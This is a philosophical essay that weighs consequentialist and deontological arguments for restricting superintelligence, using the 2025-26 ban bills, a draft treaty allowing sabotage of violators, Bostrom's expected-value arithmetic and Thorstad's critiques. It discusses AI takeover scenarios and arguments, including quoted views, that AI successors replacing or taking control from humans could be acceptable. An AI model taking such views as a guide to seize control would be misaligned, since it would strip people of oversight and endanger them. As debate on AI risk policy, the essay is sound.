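# Whether preventing catastrophe can justify restricting AI development by outcomes alone

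## What the question asks

A restriction on AI development is a rule, backed by law or force, that stops people from building some kinds of artificial intelligence. In September 2026, legislators in London and Washington introduced bills to restrict superintelligence, which means AI that far exceeds the best human minds at nearly all intellectual tasks. Nobody has built such a system. Those who want to stop it argue mainly that it might kill everyone or permanently take control of the future away from humanity. The ethical question is whether preventing a disaster of that size would be enough by itself to justify a restriction.

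Moral philosophers disagree about how far outcomes determine what is right. Consequentialism is the view that whether an act is right depends only on how good its outcomes are compared with those of the alternatives. Nobody knows outcomes in advance, so in practice consequentialists judge an act by its expected outcomes, meaning everything it might lead to, weighted by likelihood. Suppose a woman has promised to meet a friend for lunch and passes a car crash where she could help. Almost everyone, consequentialist or not, will say she should stop. The consequentialist's distinctive reason is that the promise matters only through the effects of keeping or breaking it, and those effects are small next to a life.

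Deontology is the view that some acts are wrong even when they would bring about the best outcome. Suppose a judge could calm a riot that will otherwise kill ten people by convicting a man she knows to be innocent. A deontologist will say she must not, even though one ruined life is a smaller loss than ten deaths. The rule that protects the innocent man is a constraint, which is a moral rule against doing something to a person that holds even when breaking it would do more good. A deontologist can still care a great deal about outcomes, but she thinks other things count too.

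An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or the permanent loss of most of what humanity's future could have been. A pandemic that killed everyone would be one. So would a worldwide dictatorship that nobody could ever overthrow, even if everyone alive at its start lived to old age. The Black Death was not one, although it killed a large part of Europe's population, because Europe recovered.

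### One reason, or reason enough

People who say that the danger justifies a ban can mean any of three things:

1. Preventing the catastrophe is one reason in favour of the ban.
2. Preventing the catastrophe is a sufficient reason for the ban, which needs no other.
3. Preventing the catastrophe is a sufficient reason even if the ban breaks a constraint.

Almost everyone agrees that preventing a catastrophe counts for something, including deontologists and opponents of the ban who think the danger is tiny. They disagree about whether it is enough to justify a ban. The question of whether a ban is right "on consequentialist grounds alone" is about the second and third claims on the list.

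For a consequentialist these are the same claim, because she recognises no constraints that a ban could break. Anyone else can accept one and reject the other. Suppose a town closes an old bridge because engineers give it a one-in-ten chance of collapsing this year. Drivers lose an hour a day, but nobody has a right to that particular bridge, and the lives at stake seem enough to justify the closure. Now suppose some drivers keep moving the barriers, and the only way left to keep traffic off the bridge is to jail a man who has broken no law but publishes a map of the back road to it. The same lives are at stake, but someone who thinks the closure is obviously right may well think jailing him is obviously wrong, without contradicting herself.

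### From a voluntary pause to the use of force

Proposals to slow or stop AI differ enormously in what they would do to people. From mild to severe, the main measures are these:

1. A voluntary pause: a company decides to stop or slow down. This is not a restriction, since nobody forces anybody.
2. Licensing: developers may carry on, but the largest projects need a permit.
3. A cap on computing power: nobody may train a system with more than a set amount of computation, whatever the system is for.
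4. A ban on superintelligence: nobody may build it, with or without a permit.
5. A ban on some algorithm research: nobody may work on certain ideas for making AI more capable.
6. Force against those who refuse: sanctions, sabotage or worse, aimed above all at states that never accepted the rules.

The moral question changes along this scale because the measures take different things from different people. A company that pauses owes an explanation to its shareholders and hardly anyone else. Getting a licence takes time and money, but governments already require licences of drug makers and airline pilots to prevent harm, and few people think this wrongs the pilots. A cap on computing power also stops harmless projects, because the amount of computation is only a rough sign of danger. A ban on research also limits what people may investigate and tell each other. Force can injure or kill, and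 some of its victims, such as a night guard at a data centre, will have had no part in the decision to build anything. So a person could believe that good outcomes are enough to justify requiring a licence, which no moral constraint seems to forbid, but not enough to justify an air strike.

The order is rough. A ban on something nobody can build may burden developers less today than a low cap on computing power. Every law is also backed by force, so the police will eventually enforce a licensing rule against a developer who keeps ignoring it.

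### The proposals of 2025 and 2026

The mildest current idea is called "pacing". In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, argued that AI companies should deliberately slow the improvement of their systems so that safety research can catch up. Sam Altman of OpenAI publicly backed him, and Elon Musk, whose company xAI competes with both, posted "Dario is right", according to The Jakarta Post's *AI regulation is becoming a question of national security* (2026). Phillips (2026), in *Call Me A Radical*, reports that Amodei announced on 30 November that Anthropic would delay the pretraining (the first stage of training) of its next model by at least six weeks. The company will also wait 14 days before it uses a new frontier model in research on that model's successors.

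So far this is a company restraining itself. But Amodei also wants a legal speed limit on AI that builds itself, and on the same day Altman and his colleague Greg Brockman wrote that developers should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each new capability threshold, which is close to requiring a licence. The companies have an obvious motive to want legal limits, since a firm that slows down alone falls behind. The Labour peer Hunt recounts in *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research* that Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said in January 2026 that he would advocate a pause if other companies and countries followed suit.

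Some campaigners object that slowing the development of superintelligence would not reduce the threat of extinction. Miotti, who runs ControlAI, a non-profit that lobbies for a worldwide ban, argues this in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*. The objection seems hasty, because a delay does help if safety researchers use the time well, and whether they would is a question of fact.

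In October 2025, almost a year before the talk of pacing, tens of thousands of people signed a statement calling for an outright ban on developing superintelligence. A signatory writing for RUSI, a British defence think tank, counts more than 800 prominent names among them, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Donald Trump, and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser, also signed. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) reports that the signers would lift the ban only once scientists broadly agree that superintelligence will be built safely and kept under control, and there is "strong public buy-in". An open letter of 2023 had asked for much less. It called on laboratories to stop training anything more powerful than GPT-4, then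 OpenAI's best model, for at least six months, according to a legislative draft from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders (2026).

The 2025 statement, which is not binding, would lift its proposed ban only with both scientific consensus on safety and public buy-in. Only the first condition bears directly on outcomes, because expected harm is presumably low once that consensus exists. If the scientists were satisfied but the public still said no, a strict consequentialist would have to ask whether going ahead would do more good. The signers would keep the ban, so they already rely on something besides outcomes, whether or not they would put it that way.

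On 3 September 2026 Bernie Sanders, an independent senator from Vermont, became the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). He and Greg Casar, a Democratic representative from Texas, introduced their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 23 September. The bill takes in several steps of the scale at once, as Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, describes it:

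- a permanent ban on superintelligence;
- an immediate pause on any system whose training takes 10^25 or more operations (single steps of arithmetic), which amounts to a temporary cap on computing power;
- once a new Department of Artificial Intelligence has its staff and its rules, a charter that every company building advanced AI would need, which is a licence.

People who recklessly break the proposed law could go to prison for up to 20 years, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*.

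The definition of superintelligence changed between the announcement and the bill. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of 3 September, counted any system that can match or exceed human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks". The bill they introduced covers a system that beats human performance in most domains or tasks, or one that can plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. The change matters because the earlier wording might well have covered systems that companies already sell. Banning those would take something from people now, rather than only the chance to build a machine that does not exist.

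Sanders does not argue from outcomes alone either. In his office's announcement, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, he says that the public must determine the future, not "a handful of Big Tech oligarchs". This claim is about who has the right to decide, so it would hold even if the oligarchs chose well.

Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, wrote that the bill was unlikely to pass in a Congress under Republican control. Landes reports in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* that its two versions, S. 5493 in the Senate and H.R. 10538 in the House, were still in committee after the November midterms, in which Democrats won both chambers. Sanders argued for the bill again on the Senate floor on 2 December. It will lapse if it has not passed when this Congress ends in January 2027,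 so the sponsors will probably have to reintroduce it.

In Britain the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill on 8 September 2026. ControlAI drafted it, according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*. Sobel's case is almost entirely about danger. He wrote in PoliticsHome that a superintelligence would be "a threat actor in its own right", as dangerous to the country that built it as to the rest of the world. The bill accordingly defines superintelligence as an AI system that can seriously damage the security of the United Kingdom because it can subvert or neutralise the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police.

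ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, a draft whose wording may differ in detail from the version Sobel introduced, sets heavier penalties than the American bill. Anyone who develops such a system intentionally or recklessly could go to prison for life, and a company could be fined £18 million or 10% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is more. The draft also forbids intentional work on automated AI research, meaning AI systems that carry out AI research largely on their own, under the same penalties. A defendant could not plead that she meant to "produce benefits of any kind", so a researcher who sincerely expected to cure cancer would be as guilty as one who wanted to get rich. Parliament would weigh the outcomes once, when it passed the law, and developers could not weigh them again case by case. Before prescribing precautions for developers, ministers would have to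 show Parliament why those precautions restrict no more than the threat requires.

More than 70 MPs and peers asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to back the bill, and the government replied that it was not the right approach (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). Ministers were exploring narrower measures on risks to national security, according to *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026). The bill's second reading, its first real debate, was due on 13 November. Bills from individual members rarely become law, and Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* predicted that this one would get little further without government support.

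The strictest of these proposals is a draft treaty published in November 2025 by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian non-profit. The United States and China would lead a coalition of states that would ban training runs above 10^24 operations, a tenth of the Sanders threshold. Several 2025 models had already exceeded that limit; DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, used about four times as many operations. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 operations would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would remain unrestricted. People could keep using existing AI. Any cluster of more than 16 standard AI chips (worth about $500,000 in 2025) would have to be in a monitored facility.

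Coalition members would also forbid research that leads towards superintelligence, because better algorithms would otherwise make the cap on computation ineffective. Scher and colleagues call this "primarily a descriptive statement, not a normative one", meaning that nobody can stop superintelligence without stopping the research. They may be right that the ban is necessary, but that leaves open the moral question of whether preventing superintelligence justifies it.

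The draft reaches the top of the scale too. If a state or group builds superintelligence anyway, members would begin with diplomacy and sanctions and could then use other means to "disrupt, slow, or impede" the work. That wording is broad enough to cover sabotage. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) had earlier considered a world in which states keep AI in check by threatening to sabotage each other's projects. They rated its risk of war as high and preferred a negotiated halt. Miotti wants agreements between states backed by "credible deterrence".

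The halt could last for decades. Scher and colleagues suggest conditions for lifting it that include years of success in alignment research (the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend), a consensus that its methods work on superintelligence, and strong controls on misuse. They wrote that the political will for such a treaty did not exist. In late 2026 the Trump administration still treats advanced AI as a contest with China.

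### How likely the catastrophe is

Estimates of the risk vary widely, partly because people are estimating different things. Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, wrote in 2026 that he puts the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade above 10%, according to Mondaq. Amodei has given figures between 10% and 25%, but for something going catastrophically wrong "on the scale of human civilization", which covers more than extinction. In a 2023 survey of researchers at leading AI conferences, 38% gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome such as extinction, assuming somebody builds AI that outperforms humans at every task. Scher and colleagues rightly cite this as evidence of broad concern, though the other 62% or so presumably gave a lower figure even under that assumption.

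Sceptics often reject the scenario outright rather than assigning it a low probability. An essay in the online magazine Persuasion, for example, denies that intelligence is a single measurable thing, that self-improvement can accelerate out of control, and that AI systems will develop goals of their own. The denial about self-improvement is hard to reconcile with Amodei's request for a speed limit on AI that builds itself, though as the head of an AI company he is not a neutral witness. The essay also argues, more interestingly, that advanced AI is more likely to save humanity than to destroy it, for instance by producing vaccines against engineered viruses. If that is right, the probability that matters is close to zero, and a ban might raise the total risk of extinction.

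The moral arguments all take the probability of catastrophe as an input, but some are more sensitive to it than others. A consequentialist who weighs a ban's downsides will oppose it if the probability is low enough. A deontologist who thinks that a particular ban violates a moral constraint may object to it whether the probability is 1% or 25%, unless she also believes that high enough stakes can override such constraints.

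## The argument from the value of the future

A consequentialist has to combine the probability of a catastrophe with how bad it would be. The largest estimates of how bad come from the impersonal view, which holds that possible future people count, so preventing their existence can be a loss. Suppose everyone alive freely decided to have no children, and the last person died peacefully about a century later. Nobody would have suffered or died early, but someone who holds the impersonal view would still think something terrible had happened, because all the people who could have had good lives would never exist. *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction* (Torres, 2025) recalls that the Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick called such a refusal to have children "the greatest of conceivable crimes".

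The philosopher Derek Parfit compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of humanity, and a war that kills everyone. Most people, he thought, see the bigger difference between peace and the first war. Parfit saw a much bigger one between the two wars, because survivors could rebuild and their descendants might live on Earth for another billion years. Nick Bostrom, in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), quotes the passage and develops the thought further than anyone had before. Applied to AI, it gives this argument:

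1. Humanity's future could contain an enormous amount of value.
2. An existential catastrophe would destroy nearly all of it.
3. Restricting AI development would lower the probability of such a catastrophe.
4. The restriction would cost little by comparison, mainly by delaying the benefits of advanced AI.
5. So the restriction has the highest expected value (the value of its possible outcomes, weighted by likelihood), and is right.

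The step to the conclusion assumes consequentialism. Bostrom is more cautious. He recommends maximising the probability that humanity avoids existential catastrophe, but only as a rule of thumb, because he thinks there are other moral ends. We will assume for now that a restriction would lower the risk, and return to that factual question later.

### How many lives are at stake

Bostrom starts with a deliberately modest estimate. Earth should stay habitable for at least another billion years, and he assumes that at least a billion people could live on it sustainably. If each lives for about a century, there is room for 10^16 lives, or ten thousand trillion.

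Now suppose a policy cuts the risk of an existential catastrophe by one millionth of one percentage point. As a fraction this is 10^-8, or one in a hundred million, and

10^16 lives × 10^-8 = 10^8 lives.

In expectation the policy saves a hundred million lives, a hundred times as many as a policy that is certain to save a million.

Bostrom then allows for space travel and for minds that run on computers, which raises his estimate to at least 10^52 lives of ordinary length. Even if this figure has only a 1% chance of being right, cutting the risk by a billionth of a billionth of one percentage point would be worth 10^30 lives. (Bostrom's own answer is 10^20. That seems to be a slip, and with numbers this size it hardly matters.)

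In these sums, Bostrom assumes for simplicity that two good lives are worth twice as much as one, that a life counts the same whenever somebody lives it, and that it makes no difference whether the person already exists. He thinks one could relax these assumptions somewhat. Someone who flatly rejects the last one has to base the case for restricting AI on the people now alive.

### Why a delay looks cheap

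The possibility of a vast future seems to be a reason to develop technology as fast as possible, because delay would lose many potential lives. In an earlier paper, *Astronomical Waste* (2003), Bostrom considered how many people could live in the Virgo Supercluster, the large group of galaxies that includes our own. He estimated that every second of delay in settling it would lose more than ten trillion potential lives, even if everyone living there were a biological human.

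Bostrom drew the opposite conclusion, because galaxies last for billions of years, while the delays that anyone can realistically cause or prevent last for years or decades. If the future lasts a billion years and its value is spread evenly over that time, a delay of ten million years loses 1% of the value, and an extra percentage point of existential risk loses the same amount in expectation. Bostrom therefore estimates that lowering the risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of over ten million years.

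On the same assumptions, a twenty-year pause loses two millionths of one per cent of the future's value, so it is worthwhile if it lowers the risk of catastrophe by more than two millionths of a percentage point.

The bar is this low only if development eventually resumes. Bostrom also counts permanent stagnation, in which humanity survives but never comes close to the technology it could have had, as an existential catastrophe. One of his examples is a stable global regime that blocks further technological change. If most of the value in the enormous future he describes depends on advanced AI, a ban that was never lifted would lose almost as much of that value as extinction would. The argument therefore favours restrictions that include a way to end them. The statement of October 2025 and the treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues both do. The Sanders bill would ban superintelligence permanently,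 although a later Congress could repeal it.

Temporary measures can also become permanent. Germany's three-month nuclear moratorium of 2011, after the Fukushima accident, led to a complete phase-out, whereas the biologists who paused some work on recombinant DNA in 1974 soon resumed it under safety rules. If a pause on AI had one chance in a thousand of becoming a permanent ban, it would have to lower the risk by about a tenth of a percentage point to break even, which is fifty thousand times as much as the twenty-year delay alone requires. A supporter of the pause may well think it would achieve that, but she would need evidence about the pause's effects and couldn't rely on the size of the universe.

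Bostrom's calculation also assumes that a delay would not change the quality of the eventual future. This seems reasonable for a delay of twenty years, but it is strange for one of ten million, because anyone who worries that AI might end up with the wrong values should also wonder how ten million years of cultural change would affect ours.

### If the danger never passes

People who want to restrict AI usually believe that humanity faces a high risk of extinction. A high risk that never went away would make our future short, and a short future is worth much less. David Thorstad, in *High risk, low reward* (2023), works this out with a simple model. Each century of human existence is worth v, and each carries the same probability r of extinction. We survive the present century with probability 1 − r, this one and the next with probability (1 − r)², and so on, so the expected value of the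 future is

v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r.

If r is 20%, the whole future is worth only four centuries. If r is 0.1%, it is worth 999.

Suppose we could remove all of this century's risk but none of the risk in later centuries. Let v be the value of one century and r the risk in each century. Surviving this century is then worth v/r, counting both the century itself and the expected future after it. If r is 20%, this comes to 5v. Removing the risk raises our chance of getting it from 80% to 100%, so we gain a fifth of 5v, which is v. The gain is v whatever r is, because a higher risk means more danger to remove but proportionally less future to save. One extra century for humanity is a great good, but it is worth far less than 10^16 lives.

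Thorstad also considers the case where later centuries are worth more than earlier ones, as they might be if the population grew. Suppose the tenth century from now is worth a hundred times as much as ours, the hundredth is worth ten thousand times as much, and so on. If the risk is otherwise a constant 20% per century, lowering it to 18% for this century only is still worth less than five times as much as the present century.

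The natural reply is that we live in an unusually dangerous period. The astronomer Carl Sagan thought that a civilisation which acquires the power to destroy itself either perishes quickly or learns to limit that power and becomes much safer. Suppose the risk is 20% this century but 0.01% in each century after it. Surviving this century is then worth 10,000v, and removing this century's risk gains 20% of that, or 2,000v.

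Reducing risk now is worth much less if the dangerous period lasts longer. Thorstad calculates that, with the same two levels of risk, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth 160v if the period lasts two centuries, about 27v if it lasts ten, and 0.1v if it lasts fifty. He compares two people who each have a 20% chance of dying every day. The first faces this danger for a weekend and should spend heavily on safety. The second faces it for a year, so she will almost certainly die whatever she does and might do better to enjoy the time she has.

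Bostrom's population estimate can be put into this model. With a billion people who each live for a century, v is a billion lives. Lowering this century's risk by one percentage point is then worth the following:

| Extinction risk after this century | Expected lives gained |
|---|---|
| 20% per century for ever | 50 million |
| 0.01% per century | 100 billion |
| None for a billion years | 100 trillion |

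Bostrom's figure of 10^16 lives belongs to the bottom row. Even a risk of 0.01% per century would end humanity after about a million years on average, a thousandth of the time he allows. The top row's fifty million lives is still a lot, about as many people as die worldwide in ten months. But a government could weigh that number against the medicines and wealth that a pause would postpone, and the comparison might favor either pausing or continuing.

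So much depends on whether the risk will fall. Bostrom gives several reasons to expect it to. Once people live on many planets, no disaster on one could kill everyone. There would also be fewer dangerous technologies left to discover, and an advanced civilisation would have superintelligent advice. Thorstad is doubtful. He finds the hope that humanity will grow wiser too vague to support a fall in risk of many orders of magnitude. He takes more seriously an economic model by Leopold Aschenbrenner, in which richer societies spend more on safety until the risk almost vanishes. But the model treats consumption as the source of danger, whereas people who fear AI and engineered viruses blame technology. New safety technology can also be dangerous, since a machine that can push an asteroid away from Earth can push one towards it.

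In a footnote, Thorstad sets aside the possibility that matters most here, that AI itself might end the dangerous period. If only a safe superintelligence can bring the risk down, a permanent ban would prevent what makes the future so valuable. If the ban itself is supposed to keep the risk down, somebody has to enforce it for a million years or so, and one successful violation could be enough to undo it. A temporary restriction avoids both problems. Humanity may have to get through the building of the first superintelligence only once, and if the restriction makes that go well, the risk afterwards could be low.

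Nobody knows which row of the table is right. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, a reply to Thorstad, quotes the philosopher Nick Beckstead, who thinks it overconfident to give either a very high or a very low probability to humanity's surviving for a billion years. This uncertainty helps the argument. Suppose someone thinks there is a 90% chance that the risk will stay at 20% forever and a 10% chance that it will drop to 0.01% after this century. For her, removing this century's risk is worth 0.9v plus 200v. That is about a tenth of what it would be worth if she were certain that the risk would drop, but about two hundred times what it would be worth if she were certain that it would stay at 20%. Thorstad (2024), in *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, argues that correcting three common errors brings the value of reducing these risks well below the leading estimates,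 perhaps far enough to threaten the case for making it a priority. But Bostrom's estimates are so high that even much lower ones could support a restriction with moderate drawbacks.

### Whether AI successors would make up the loss

Unlike an asteroid, a superintelligence that killed everyone would still exist afterwards and might settle the galaxies itself. Some critics of delaying AI argue that this undermines the utilitarian case for delay. Utilitarianism is a form of consequentialism that judges outcomes only by well-being and counts everyone's well-being equally. If the AIs were conscious and happy, the critics say, most of the value in Bostrom's sums would still come into existence, but as the well-being of AIs rather than humans. The deaths of eight billion people would still be a horror, but they account for almost none of the 10^16 lives.

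The critics accept that a utilitarian could favor delay for other reasons, such as expecting AIs to have no experiences, to suffer terribly, or to care less than people do about well-being. But they think advocates of a pause seldom argue for these claims, and tacitly rely on a preference for the human species as such. Utilitarians have traditionally rejected such preferences, which is why many of them care about farm animals. The critics compare an AI takeover to the ordinary turnover of generations, in which everyone now alive also dies and people with different values inherit the world.

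The usual definitions of "humanity" could include AI successors. Bostrom uses the word to mean intelligent life that originated on Earth, whatever its species. Torres points out that the philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill likewise count non-biological descendants as human if their moral status is at least comparable to ours. On such a definition, an AI that killed us all and took our place might not have caused human extinction. Torres likens this scenario to genocide rather than omnicide, the killing of everyone. Two people who agree that we must prevent human extinction may therefore want quite different outcomes.

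One reply is that nobody knows whether the AIs would be conscious. An AI would need goals and great skill to take over the world, but it is an open question whether anything that has goals also has experiences. A chess program aims at checkmate, but few people think it feels anything when it loses. In one of Bostrom's examples of a failed future, unconscious machines replace us and build a rich, capable civilisation that nobody is there to enjoy.

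Others reply that AIs would probably care about the wrong things. We share genes, upbringing and culture with our children, so the next generation will value much of what we value. We would have no such reason to expect shared values from an AI that had defied and killed its makers. The critics answer that developers train AI systems on human writing, so the systems may share some of our values, and that in any case we don't know whether an AI civilisation would be better or worse than ours.

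How much these doubts matter depends on how valuable an AI future would be on average. Suppose it would be worth k times as much as a human one. If k is 0.9, a tenth of the loss remains, and the policy that cut the risk by a millionth of a percentage point still saves ten million expected lives. The loss disappears only if k reaches 1, so the chance that AIs would do better than us must fully offset the chance that nobody would be there to benefit. Ignorance alone is a poor reason to assume that k is 1, or any other number.

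Even someone who would be glad for AIs to inherit the universe has a reason to wait, because she should first want to know that they are conscious and that their lives would go well. By Bostrom's arithmetic, it would be worth waiting millions of years to improve the odds of that by a single percentage point. This seems to me the best reply to the critics, because their objection to insisting that the future belong to humans is hardly an objection to taking more time to decide who inherits it.

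The critics' objections also don't apply to every form of consequentialism, because a consequentialist can value things other than well-being. Robert Adams, a philosopher whom Bostrom quotes, bases concern for the future on a commitment to humanity as a vast shared project that includes its sciences, arts and traditions. A consequentialist who counts the continuation of this project as part of what makes an outcome good has an outcome-based reason to prefer that humans survive. However, she can't simply multiply the project's value by 10^16. The project may matter enormously, but it isn't obviously a million times more valuable if a million times as many people take part.

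If k is greater than 1, a utilitarian might have to welcome our replacement. *Suicidal Compassion* (2026), a guest essay published by AI Frontiers in September, alleges that for this reason utilitarians at AI companies might risk human extinction for the sake of a universe full of blissful machines. The essay starts from an old objection to utilitarianism, that a being able to turn resources into happiness far more efficiently than we can would have first claim on all of them. It quotes a paper by Carl Shulman and Bostrom, who wrote that total well-being would in the long run be "much greater" in a world populated by such digital beings than by life as we know it. It also paraphrases a compromise from that paper that leaves humans 0.01% of all resources.

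A strict utilitarian convinced that k was well above 1, and forced to choose between guaranteed human survival and a good chance of far more well-being among AIs, ought to gamble with our survival. That theoretical argument is sound, but the evidence that anyone at an AI company would take the gamble is much weaker. The essay quotes the computer scientist Rich Sutton, who said that human extinction would be acceptable if we really were holding the universe back, but it classes him as an accelerationist, someone who wants more intelligence rather than more well-being. Two others it quotes don't call for extinction. Matthew Adelstein would hand control to "philosophically reflective AIs" because he expects them to answer moral questions better than we do. Tom Davidson wrote that a human takeover, by which he meant a takeover by one person, might be worse than an AI takeover.

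The AI Frontiers essay quotes no one at the leading companies who endorses human extinction. It bases its account of their outlook largely on personal ties, including a shared house and two marriages, to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. It acknowledges that perhaps none of the people it names would endorse extinction. It also cites researcher Andrew Critch's estimate that about 10% of AI professionals are comfortable with extinction because they think AI would be morally superior, but doesn't explain how he arrived at the figure.

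The essay's remedy is Eigenism, a theory that we should weigh other people's well-being by how closely connected we are to them. This would protect humans against being replaced by AIs that we have little connection to. But we are also barely connected to people born in a million years, so they would count for very little, and the argument could no longer rely on the enormous number of future people.

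Torres avoids this difficulty by rejecting the impersonal view. Torres thinks extinction is bad only because of the suffering and early deaths it would involve. An AI that killed eight billion people would have done something terrible that no civilisation it built afterwards could make up for. On this view, the 10^16 lives don't count towards the case for a restriction, which has to rest on what would happen to people who actually exist.

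### Tiny probabilities of enormous value

Many people find Bostrom's larger sums absurd because they seem to justify almost anything. Suppose a government can either buy a vaccine that will certainly save a billion lives or fund a machine that, its inventor admits, has a one in 10^20 chance of preventing extinction. If the future holds 10^52 lives, the machine saves 10^32 lives in expectation, compared with 10^9 for the vaccine. An inventor with an even less plausible machine could then win the money by promising an even larger future. Philosophers call this problem fanaticism, and many take it as a reason to distrust expected value when probabilities are tiny.

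It is hard to say where the reasoning goes wrong. Suppose you are certain to live ten more good years, and someone offers you a 99.9% chance of a thousand years instead, with a 0.1% chance of immediate death. You might well accept. They then offer to make the prize a hundred times longer if you give up another thousandth of your chance, and they keep repeating the offer. Each trade looks worth taking, but after enough of them you will almost certainly die immediately, with only a minuscule chance of an unimaginably long life. To avoid this, you have to refuse some trade in which the extra danger is slight and the prize is a hundred times bigger, or deny that a series of improvements adds up to an improvement. Philosophers including Hayden Wilkinson, and Nick Beckstead with Teruji Thomas, have worked on this problem, but it has no generally accepted solution.

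We don't need one to decide about AI if the risk is several per cent. Toby Ord, a philosopher who studies existential risk, puts the chance that unaligned AI causes an existential catastrophe within a century at about one in ten, according to Torres, who is sceptical of such scenarios. If a treaty lowered that risk from 10% to 9%, it would have a one in a hundred chance of preventing a catastrophe. People act on smaller chances whenever they insure a house or fasten a seat belt. A government can consistently refuse to fund the inventor's machine and still sign the treaty.

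The argument can still depend on a tiny probability if a very large future is very unlikely. The figure of 10^16 lives assumes that humanity lasts for a billion years. If you think the chance of that is one in a hundred, a treaty that lowers the AI risk by one percentage point has a one in ten thousand chance of securing it, which is small but not extreme. If you think the chance is one in 10^15, the objection applies in full, and the case for the treaty should rest on a more modest future.

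The probability also depends on whose act we are judging. A treaty between the United States and China might change the risk by a percentage point, while one MP's vote for Sobel's bill would change it by far less. Single votes generally have little effect, but most people think a small chance of changing an important decision is a good reason to vote.

A sceptic may object that nobody has measured a risk of several per cent, and that the true figure could be one in a million. Bostrom points out that an argument for a very low risk may contain a mistake. Suppose there is a one in twenty chance that the sceptic's argument is flawed, and that the risk is 10% if it is. The overall risk is then about 0.5%, which is five thousand times the sceptic's estimate. This reasoning only works if there is independent support for the 10%, since otherwise anybody could justify a high estimate just by doubting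 a reassuring argument. The same kind of doubt applies to arguments for restrictions. A treaty that looks certain to reduce the danger might increase it if someone has made a mistake.

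## Whether a restriction would lower the risk

In Bostrom's argument, the value of a policy is the value of the future multiplied by the amount of risk the policy removes. If a restriction removes no risk, its value is zero however many people might one day live, and if it adds risk, a bigger future makes the restriction worse. A campaigner who thinks nobody has the right to build superintelligence can support a restriction even if it doesn't lower the risk, but a consequentialist can't ignore that question, because her only reason for the restriction is its outcome.

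A restriction could remove some risk from AI and add risk elsewhere, so it lowers the total only if it removes more than it adds. The example below, for a five-year international pause, uses invented numbers, each of which is a change in the probability of an existential catastrophe.

| Effect of the pause | Percentage points |
|---|---|
| Researchers have more time to make AI safe | 3.0 removed |
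| Less careful developers gain ground | 0.8 added |
| Enforcement concentrates power in a few hands | 0.6 added |
| Progress stored up during the pause arrives all at once | 0.4 added |
| Other dangers that AI would have reduced last longer | 0.5 added |
| The pause never ends | 0.3 added |

On these estimates, the pause removes 3.0 − 0.8 − 0.6 − 0.4 − 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.4 points of risk, which is a lot if the future is anywhere near as large as Bostrom thinks. If the chance that the pause never ends is 0.8% instead of 0.3%, the pause adds 0.1 points and is a mistake. The verdict therefore depends on the difference between a 0.3% and a 0.8% chance, which nobody can determine by studying the history of moratoria.

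The effects also conflict. Stricter inspections would make it harder for developers to be careless, but they would also give the inspectors more power.

### A pause that works perfectly

*On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (Carlsmith 2026) is the fullest attempt to weigh these effects. Carlsmith works at Anthropic but writes for himself. He begins with an ideal case, in which the pause binds everyone, starts and stops for good reasons, and has no side effects except delaying the technology. Only two of the main effects in the table then remain, which are that the pause removes the AI risk and that other dangers last longer.

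Carlsmith puts the risk of existential catastrophe from everything except AI at about 0.1% a year, or roughly 10% over a century. If safe superintelligence would end that risk completely, each year of delay adds 0.1 percentage points of risk, so the delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk from AI by more than that. Someone who counts only the people now alive needs a bigger reduction, closer to one point, because about 0.75% of them die each year. Carlsmith thinks a pause could easily meet either standard for a few years, though perhaps not for decades, since researchers would presumably solve the easier safety problems first.

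On this test, the size of the AI risk matters less than how fast it is falling. A 3% risk that fell by half a percentage point a year would give us a reason to wait, but a 30% risk that no research could lower would not, unless we meant never to build the AI. The post *a simple model of agi deployment risk* supposes that the AI risk falls by a tenth of its current level every year, with the same 0.1% annual risk from other sources. Waiting then lowers the total risk until the AI risk is down to about 1%, which takes about 28 years if it starts at 20%.

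Carlsmith complains that supporters of a pause sometimes defend it even if the risk is 1% or less, without asking how fast research is reducing that risk. They also set very high standards for ending it, such as a formal proof of safety or an overwhelming consensus. The October 2025 statement sets a similar standard by requiring scientific consensus. Scientists might well still disagree years after further delay had begun to do more harm than good.

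How long a pause must last also depends on how people use it. Carlsmith wants AI systems to do much of the alignment research, because human researchers are few and slow. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares think the problem is too hard for humans at their current intelligence, so they would first use the time to enhance it. Carlsmith expects biological methods of enhancement to take more than a decade. A pause that long would need stronger enforcement than a shorter one and would leave more time for other catastrophes to occur.

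### Keeping the pause in force

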